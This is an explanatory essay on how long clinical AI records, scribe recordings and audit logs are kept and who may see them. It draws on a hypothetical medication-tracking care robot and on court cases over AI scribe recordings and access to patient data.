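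If the agency replaces her name with a code in the event records, a thief or a curious employee would see only that client 118 opened a box at eight. The records are still not anonymous, because someone at the agency must keep the key that links codes to names. The key should be in a separate system, and the agency should log every use of it.

Keeping records for three years takes little storage. Two dose decisions and two summaries a day produce 1,460 event records a year for each client. At 2 kilobytes each, that is about 3 megabytes per client per year, or 600 megabytes for all two hundred robots. A US agency that follows the broad reading of HIPAA could keep the records for six years and still need little storage.

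The short retention periods carry a legal risk if the robot counts as high-risk. The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months but does not specify whether a camera clip is part of the log or an input that the log refers to. For remote biometric identification, the Act expressly requires logs to include input data that produced a match. It has no similar requirement for other systems, and it allows data protection law to set a different period, so deleting clips after 72 hours is defensible. The manufacturer should write down this reasoning in advance. The event record should still show that a clip existed and when the software deleted it. The software should also save important moments in the movement data, such as a collision or an emergency stop, as separate event records before it deletes the raw data.

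The agency can also record information from the clips before deleting them. Suppose staff check 50 randomly chosen clips a week, from clients who have agreed to this, and note only the detector's score and whether the dose was taken. After a year the agency has 2,600 records without images. It can use them to estimate how often entries with a given score are false, and it can keep that estimate indefinitely.

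### A harm discovered two years later

Suppose a blood test two years after the woman's fall shows kidney damage, which untreated high blood pressure can cause. Her doctor wants to know how many evening tablets she missed in the year before the fall, while the robot was reporting that she had taken them. The agency put a hold on the records of the evening before the fall, but nobody reported a problem with any other evening at the time.

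If the agency had kept its logs only for the Act's minimum of six months, it would now have the held records from one evening. For the rest of the year, the only evidence would be her medical record, which states that she took her tablets. The agency could no longer use the logs to identify the false entries.

Under the longer schedule, the event records for that year still exist, and the agency can use the key to find hers. The record of software changes shows that the lower threshold applied for the last 21 evenings. Suppose ten of her entries in that time scored between 0.80 and 0.90, and the checked clips show that 40 percent of such entries are false. She probably missed about four doses on those evenings. If 2 percent of entries with higher scores are false, the other 355 evenings add about seven more. The estimated total is eleven missed doses in a year, or 3 percent.

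Her doctor would probably conclude that the missed tablets do not explain the damage and look for another cause. The log would then have helped the patient and protected the manufacturer from a weak claim. Doubtful scores on two hundred evenings would have led to a very different conclusion.

The estimate assumes that the detector is as accurate for her as for other clients, which may be wrong. If she usually drinks a glass of water at eight, the detector may have been wrong far more often. Her own clips would show how often, but the software deleted them within 72 hours. Storing them would have been affordable, since two clips a day from two hundred homes come to 146,000 a year, or about 730 gigabytes. But the agency would also have had 146,000 videos of old people in their kitchens, nearly all of which nobody would ever need. For most clients, a more exact answer to a question that rarely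 comes up doesn't justify that intrusion, although someone who wants her clips kept for longer should be able to ask for it.

The schedule fails if the harm is discovered after four years, because by then the agency has only the software changes and the overall counts. Those could show that the detector was unreliable at the time, but not what happened with this woman's tablets. An agency could choose five years instead of three, and probably should for drugs whose harm develops slowly.

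A retention period can also be met only if the records outlast the company holding them. The AI Act requires member states to arrange for a provider's technical documentation to remain available if the provider goes bankrupt, but it does not require this for logs. Logs stored only on the manufacturer's servers may be lost if the company closes or the agency switches suppliers. The agency should therefore receive its own copy every night, in a format its staff can open without the manufacturer's software.

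## Who may see the records

Most of the disputes that have reached court so far concern ambient scribes, because each visit produces several records and different people want different ones. Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* lists audio, transcripts, summaries, draft notes and system logs. Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News* adds prompts, confidence scores and alternative recommendations. Hospitals have to decide which of these belong in the legal medical record.

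### Raphael v. Mantei

Gail Renee Raphael last saw her primary care doctor in March 2026, with an automated scribe running, according to Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* The visit was a telehealth appointment with the Vancouver Clinic in Washington State. Henry's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that the doctor had tried and failed to find Raphael a rheumatologist, and at the end of the visit told Raphael she was withdrawing as her doctor. The scribe, DAX, recorded the conversation. It drafts a summary of each visit, which the doctor edits into the final note.

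Raphael asked the Clark County Superior Court for a preliminary injunction, an order a court can issue before a full trial, to get the recording. On August 7, the judge held that she had no right to it.

Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 70.02 RCW* (2023) gives patients a right to examine and copy their recorded health care information within 15 working days. It defines health care information as any information, "oral or recorded in any form or medium", that identifies a patient and directly relates to the patient's care. A provider may refuse if it compiled the information and uses it solely for litigation, quality assurance, peer review or administrative purposes. The case depended on whether a scribe's recording has an administrative purpose.

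The clinic argued that it does. The American Medical Association (AMA) and two state associations supported the clinic in an amicus brief, a submission from someone who is not a party to the case. Put together, their argument runs:

1. The record of a patient's care is the doctor's final note. Only the note reflects professional judgement, and clinicians use only the note to treat her.
2. A scribe's recording is temporary material from which the doctor makes the note, like dictation or handwritten jottings.
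3. By long practice, such material is not part of the record, and new technology does not change that.
4. Helping a doctor write a note is an administrative purpose.
5. The recording has no other purpose, so the clinic may refuse to release it.

The judge agreed, taking the ordinary meaning of "administrative purpose" to be "for the internal operation or use of an institution".

The argument for access starts from what the recording contains:

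1. It contains the patient's own account of her health and the doctor's replies, so it is information about her care.
2. The legislature found that patients need access to their information partly so that they can correct mistakes in it.
3. To show that a note is wrong, a patient needs evidence of the conversation that does not come from the note.
4. The recording is usually the only such evidence.
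5. The court should therefore read the exemption narrowly enough to leave the recording within her reach.

The comparison with handwritten jottings is the weakest part of the clinic's case. Jottings contain what the doctor chose to write down, so a doctor who misheard the patient probably made the same mistake in both the jottings and the note. A recording preserves the conversation before anyone has selected from it. The recording matters more when software writes the first draft, because the software may introduce a mistake that the doctor never made. But the patient's fourth premise is not always true, because she may have brought a friend or made her own recording with the doctor's agreement.

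The judge's definition is also very wide. A clinic uses its final notes internally too, for instance when one doctor takes over from another. The word "solely" keeps the exemption from covering the notes themselves. Elsewhere, the act lists examples of general administrative activities, including compliance, customer service and mergers. Writing up a consultation is not among them, although the list is not exhaustive.

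This is one trial judge's reading of one state's act, and other courts need not follow it. No appeal appears to have been reported. Under the ruling, a clinic may refuse a request but does not have to. The exemption applies to health care information, so the recording presumably still counts as that, and the act's other rules should still protect it. One of them requires a provider to keep existing information while a patient's request for it is pending, so a clinic should not let the audio be deleted before it answers.

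The AMA and its allies also wanted protection from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. Even if a patient cannot get a recording by asking for it, a court might still be able to order its release in a malpractice case. Patients may hesitate to go to court to find out under this act, because the court must award legal fees to whoever wins.

### HIPAA's designated record set

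HIPAA, a federal law, separately gives American patients the right to see and copy the information in their *designated record set*. This set consists of the provider's medical and billing records about the patient, plus any other records the provider uses, even in part, to make decisions about patients. It includes records a vendor holds for the provider.

McDermott's *All about AI scribes* concludes that a scribe's recording and transcript may belong to this set, depending on the context, the timing and how the doctor works. One doctor might sign the drafted note and never open the transcript, while another goes back to it the next morning to check which dose the patient mentioned, then writes a prescription. The second patient has the stronger claim to see the transcript, because her doctor used it to make a decision about her. A log of who opened each transcript would show whether the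 doctor had gone back to it.

Thompson Coburn's *Compliance Considerations and Practical Guidance for Deploying AI Scribes in Healthcare* advises providers to specify in their policies whether audio and draft transcripts are part of the designated record set. That would help the staff who answer requests, but a policy cannot exclude a record that doctors use to make decisions.

The same test applies to other AI records. If a doctor orders antibiotics because of a sepsis score, the patient has a good claim to see the score but a weaker claim to see values that only engineers look at. If the provider refuses access, she can complain to the federal health department, but she cannot sue under HIPAA itself.

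Raphael's request might well have succeeded in the European Union. A recording of a patient's voice is personal data, and the GDPR entitles the patient to a copy while the clinic holds it. The clinic would have to consider the doctor's rights as well, but it could not refuse merely because the recording served an administrative purpose.

### Patients who did not want a recording

Other patients have sued over being recorded at all. *Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare*, filed in San Diego in November 2025, accuses a hospital group of secretly recording conversations between doctors and patients, according to Fisher Phillips' *New Class Action Targets Healthcare AI Recordings*. Sisson's *Does AI belong in the exam room?* reports that the suit objects to the lack of written consent. The complaint also alleges that the patient's chart listed him as having agreed to the recording when nobody had asked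 him.

*Washington v. Sutter Health* followed in April 2026, and at least two more suits followed in November. One, in Pennsylvania, claims that providers' use of AI violates the state's wiretapping law (O'Brien, 2026, *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*). The other is against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. According to the complaint, nobody told the family that the scribe, made by Abridge, was preserving "every word spoken in the room" (WHIO, 2026, *Dayton Children's Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool*).

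Van Alstin (2026) reports in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* that the parent who brought the suit has two children who received care at the hospital, including mental health care. The complaint alleges that recordings went to Abridge's servers and that the company used them to improve its products. The parent is seeking damages and a court order to stop the hospital from using the software. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations and says its tools are secure and comply with HIPAA.

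These are allegations, not findings, and some details may need qualifying. The Dayton complaint alleges that the hospital had adopted the scribe across all its clinics by May 2025. A local television report from about that time said around a quarter of the hospital's providers used it. Both could be true if every clinic had the software but most providers didn't use it.

The suits rely mainly on wiretapping and medical confidentiality laws. Alston & Bird, a law firm, warns hospitals that HIPAA does not fully protect them, because these laws may impose their own consent requirements. The laws can also let patients claim *statutory damages*, a set sum that requires no proof of financial loss. California's wiretapping law sets the sum at $5,000 per violation, so 1,000 unlawful recordings would cost $5 million. Sums like this encourage hospitals to settle, and if they do, a court may never establish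 what happened.

Cleveland hospitals say that AI scribes give doctors more time with patients, according to *What AI scribes mean for Cleveland patients* (Hack, 2026). Asking permission to use a scribe takes little effort. CTRC's *Ambient Listening AI Scribe Consent Guide* (2026) explains that in California everyone in the room must explicitly agree, but spoken agreement is enough. It suggests that staff note in the chart that they explained the scribe and whether the patient consented.

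A sentence like that is easy to put in a template, so it may appear even if nobody asked the patient. If the patient later denies having agreed, the best evidence is the first minute of the recording, but a hospital that has deleted the audio has only the sentence. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario dealt with a similar dispute, in which a patient and a provider gave different accounts of whether the patient had agreed to have three virtual visits recorded.

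In Washington, a clinic can refuse to give a patient her recording only if it uses the recording solely for an exempt purpose, such as writing the note. If a vendor also uses the recording to improve its products, a patient could argue that the exemption no longer applies. Nothing in the published accounts of Raphael's case suggests that anyone used her recording this way, but a clinic that intends to rely on the ruling should check whether its vendor contract allows such use.

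### Deleting the audio

How long a scribe's audio is kept depends entirely on the vendor, and no particular regulation covers it, according to Midwest Medical Edition's *Virtual Scribing*. Deleting the audio quickly protects patients, because nobody can then steal it or demand it in a divorce case. A recording may include a remark about a husband's drinking, a child's voice or a long account of an assault, most of which a doctor would leave out of the note. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that patients and practitioners worry about recordings of mental health visits.

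Deleting the audio also removes the evidence of errors in the note, such as a scribe wrongly writing "denies chest pain". In Washington, a patient who notices an error can ask for a correction, and the provider must respond within ten days. If the provider refuses, she can add a statement of disagreement, and the provider must mark the entry as disputed. But without the audio, another doctor reading the chart cannot tell who is right.

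Deleting recordings can also harm doctors. If a doctor warned a patient about a drug's side effects and the scribe left the warning out of the notes, the recording might have been the doctor's best defence.

The deletion period for audio should start when the patient can read the note. If a clinic deletes audio seven days after the visit and the doctor signs the note on the fifth day, the patient has two days to notice a mistake. If it deletes audio 14 days after publishing the note, and pauses deletion when either side disputes the text, most patients who read their notes will have a fair chance to catch mistakes in time. The clinic's contract needs to require the vendor to delete its copy on the same schedule, because deleting only the clinic's copy achieves little.

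As with the robot's camera clips, staff can check a random sample of visit recordings before deletion and keep only the results. Twenty visits a week come to 1,040 a year. If 3 percent of the notes contain a serious error, the sample would give reviewers about 31 to learn from. Patients should know that staff may listen to their recordings for this purpose.

While a recording exists, the patient should be able to hear it. She was there and has already heard most of it, so the usual privacy objection is weak. Doctors might speak more guardedly if they expect clips to appear online, which is a real drawback, but patients can already repeat what their doctors tell them. It is reasonable to withhold any part in which a relative spoke to the doctor alone.

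For some other refusals, such as when the information might injure the patient's health, Washington's act already lets the patient choose a second clinician to examine it instead. Clinics could offer the same for disputed recordings.

### Who looked at the file: Pankki S

In the United States, a patient has only a limited right to find out who has read her records. Washington's act entitles her to a list of disclosures from the past six years, except those made for treatment, payment and the provider's own operations. HIPAA has similar exceptions, and neither law gives her a right to the hospital's ordinary access log.

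The EU's Court of Justice considered a right of this kind in the Pankki S case in June 2023. An employee of a Finnish bank who was also a customer learned that colleagues had viewed his customer data in late 2013. In 2018, after losing his job there, he asked the bank who had looked, when, and why. The bank refused to name the staff but said it had been checking for a conflict of interest, because he shared a surname with a debtor connected to one of his clients.

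The court held that the GDPR entitled him to the dates and purposes of the consultations, but not to the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions, unless he needed the names to exercise his rights effectively. Even then, the employees' rights would have to be taken into account.

This ruling would have given the nurse in *I v. Finland* part of what she wanted. Her hospital would have had to tell her when staff had opened her file and why, if it still had the log. The court's rule about names protects employees who follow instructions, so it does not clearly protect a colleague who looks out of curiosity. A hospital could start by giving a patient the date, the reader's role and the reason for each access. If it cannot find a reason for an access, it should investigate, and the patient may then need the name to make a complaint.

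The hospital can name the AI program and its version in every entry, since an AI system doesn't need its identity protected. The person who was using the program may need the same protection as any other employee.

### Audit logs in malpractice cases

Lawyers have used hospital audit logs as evidence for years, most often to check whether somebody changed a note after a patient came to harm. They can also use them to find out when staff saw a result. In *Vargas v. Lee* (2019), a trial judge refused to make a hospital produce the audit trail for the period just after a patient's operation. A New York appeals court ordered the hospital to produce it because the trail was likely to contain evidence about the timing and substance of the patient's care, and about whether his records were complete and unaltered.

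Suppose a doctor writes in her notes that she reviewed an AI warning at 14:00, but the log shows she first opened it at 19:00. The patient's lawyer will ask about the five-hour discrepancy. In another case, the log might show that a doctor accused of ignoring a warning never received it.

Evidence in a case about one patient must not expose others. In *Volkert v. Fairbank Construction Co.* (Washington Court of Appeals, 2019), a man suing a company demanded every medical report that an expert witness had previously prepared for litigation, hoping to show that she was biased. The trial court ordered her to produce them, but the appeals court used the state's health information act to protect the other patients. A request for every alert that a doctor has dismissed would raise the same problem. The hospital could usually supply the dates, scores and responses without the patients' names.

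Few malpractice cases about AI-drafted notes can have finished yet, because AI scribes became widespread only in 2025 and 2026, according to *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes* in the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts. *Always On*, from the malpractice insurer ProAssurance, advises practices to teach staff what the software captures and to ask lawyers how discovery rules apply.

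Many clinicians worry more about their overrides. In the Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model, about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. A doctor who dismissed 80 such alerts without looking at the patients would be right 70 times and wrong ten. Only those ten are likely to lead to a lawsuit. In court, the log will show a warning, a click on "dismiss" and a patient who became very ill, and the 70 correct dismissals may never come up. A doctor who expects this has a reason to order antibiotics for all 80 patients.

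Overrides should not be hidden, because hospitals need the records to find bad alerts and patients may need them to prove negligence. Instead, anyone who relies on an override should have to include the alert's accuracy at that hospital, the number of other alerts the doctor received on the shift, and what she knew about the patient. US law protects certain analyses that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations, but not the original records. Hospitals can follow the same division, so that courts can obtain the facts of an override while staff discuss the reasons candidly in a protected review.

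### Access for each claimant

These cases support giving different people different levels of access. The University of Washington's health system already does this, and its disclosure policy has separate sections for family and friends, employers, oversight bodies, courts and police.

A *patient* needs enough access to check and contest what a provider has recorded about her. She should get the AI outputs that concern her, her notes, any surviving recording, and a list of who opened her file and why. Someone else, such as a controlling partner, could make her log in and show them these records, so she should be able to keep sensitive items out of her online account and ask for them in person.

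*Relatives* often need to know whether someone is safe, but they rarely need the underlying data for that. A son who looks after his father's medicines may need to know about a missed dose, but not what his father told a chatbot about him. Patients should choose which kinds of record each relative sees, and be able to change their minds. If a patient cannot choose, a relative with legal authority should see only the records needed for the decision at hand.

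*Clinicians* treating the patient need recent outputs immediately, along with any warning that an output is doubtful. Too much detail would slow them down. They should have access only to the records of patients they are treating, because with open access some might look up neighbours and colleagues. In an emergency, any clinician should be able to open the file by entering a reason, which someone else reviews afterwards. Clinicians also need the full record of their own overrides in case anyone questions those decisions.

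The clinicians' *employer* has to find faulty systems and unsafe practice, but it could also use the records to punish staff for disagreeing with the software. As with monitoring, totals are usually enough, and the log should record a manager's reason for opening an individual clinician's records. A patient's employer should not see any of these records unless the patient agrees or the law requires it.

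*Vendors* need inputs, outputs and settings to diagnose faults, and they have a commercial interest in the rest of the records. Records with codes instead of names are enough for most repairs. Using conversations to improve a product is a separate purpose that needs separate permission, and a claim that the data are "de-identified" should not settle the matter. McCarthy Tétrault's *AI scribes and privacy risks* cites a warning from British Columbia's privacy commissioner that such data may still be personal information if someone could combine them with other information to identify a patient. Hospitals have some bargaining power, since a vendor that wants their transcripts may be withholding its model's reasoning text from them. *Before AI scribes become mandatory, medicine should look at the black box* (Lewis, 2026) argues for settling patients' control over recordings before doctors have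 to use scribes.

*Regulators* need comparable counts from many sites, and full records when something serious happens. A central store of every patient's AI records would attract thieves and tempt other government departments to find new uses for it. Hospitals can keep the records and send regulators totals, as long as regulators have the power to demand the full records.

An *investigator* needs the widest access, including the raw data, the settings, recent changes and the names of those involved. This access should cover one incident and end when the investigation does, and the system should log what the investigator opens. Police may want recordings for reasons unrelated to care. The Washington State Hospital Association's *Law enforcement guide* (2025) describes hospitals as responsible for both protecting patients' confidentiality and working with the police. Staff should ask for a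 court order or another clear legal basis, unless someone is in immediate danger.

### A public register of clinical AI

The *public* needs to know which systems hospitals use and how well they work, but has no claim to anyone's individual records. Existing lists provide only some of this information. The FDA publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised, but it doesn't show patients which ones their hospital uses. The AI Act provides for a public database of stand-alone high-risk systems, but it does not include AI medical devices.

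One proposal is a public register of clinical AI, like the registers of city algorithms that Amsterdam and Helsinki opened in 2020. Each hospital would list every AI system it uses in care, with its purpose, supplier, version, start date and the person responsible. The register should also include each system's accuracy at that hospital, the number of times it has been used and any confirmed faults. A patient could then find out that her hospital had used a faulty version in the month she was there, and ask about her own case.

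The register could display "not measured" as prominently as a bad result, because hospitals may object that honest figures will make them look worse than hospitals that measure nothing. Readers can identify people from small numbers, so a clinic that treated one tetanus patient should not publish that patient's result. Hospitals should also leave out individual clinicians' override rates, which readers could easily misinterpret without knowing how good the alerts were.

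Courts sometimes order hospitals to release records they would rather withhold, so a hospital can't assume that a safety record will stay confidential just because staff wrote it for internal use. In 2020 the Washington Court of Appeals held that neither the exemption for quality improvement nor the one for infection reporting prevented the release of records about infections at Seattle Children's Hospital. But it sent the case back to the trial court to make sure that the release would protect patients' privacy.

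### Access to the robot's records

The woman's claim to the camera clip and the score is stronger than Raphael's. The care robot's manufacturer could use the clinic's argument from his case and say that "dose taken" is the record and the clip is temporary material from which the robot made it. But that argument depended on a doctor who reviewed the draft and applied professional judgement. Nobody reviewed "dose taken" before it reached the agency's app, and the clip and the score are the only way to check it apart from the tablet box.

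A defensible arrangement for her records would be:

| Who | Routine access | Access after the fall |
|---|---|---|
| The woman | Each entry and its basis, in plain words; who opened her records, when and why | The clip, the full event record and recent changes to the settings |
| Her daughter | What her mother has chosen to share | The same as her mother, if her mother agrees or the daughter has legal authority |
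| Her nurse and doctor | Recent doses, with doubtful entries marked | Her full dose history and the tablet counts |
| The agency's manager | Totals for all the robots | Her event records, with a logged reason |
| The manufacturer | Scores, errors and versions, under a code | The clip, if she agrees, for this investigation only |
| The regulator | Yearly counts | The event's records, and a search for similar events in other homes |
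| An independent investigator | None | Everything relevant to that night, until the investigation ends |
| The public | The robot's entry in the register | A summary that does not identify her |

The woman may be in hospital and too confused to consent for several days. The agency should immediately stop the robot from deleting the clip, which doesn't require anyone to watch it. Her doctor needs the dose history right away and can have it without the pictures. If the investigation can't wait for her to recover, the agency should follow the legal rules for deciding on her behalf and let only the investigator watch the clip.

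The daughter's access is the hardest to decide. She found her mother on the floor, and she wants to know why the robot told her that her mother had taken her tablets. If the clip shows her mother drinking a large whisky, her mother may be happy for her to know about the missed tablets but not about the whisky. The agency can tell the daughter that the detector wrongly recorded a drink as a dose, that the score barely passed a threshold the manufacturer had recently lowered, and that it is checking other homes. It can let her mother decide what to do about the clip.
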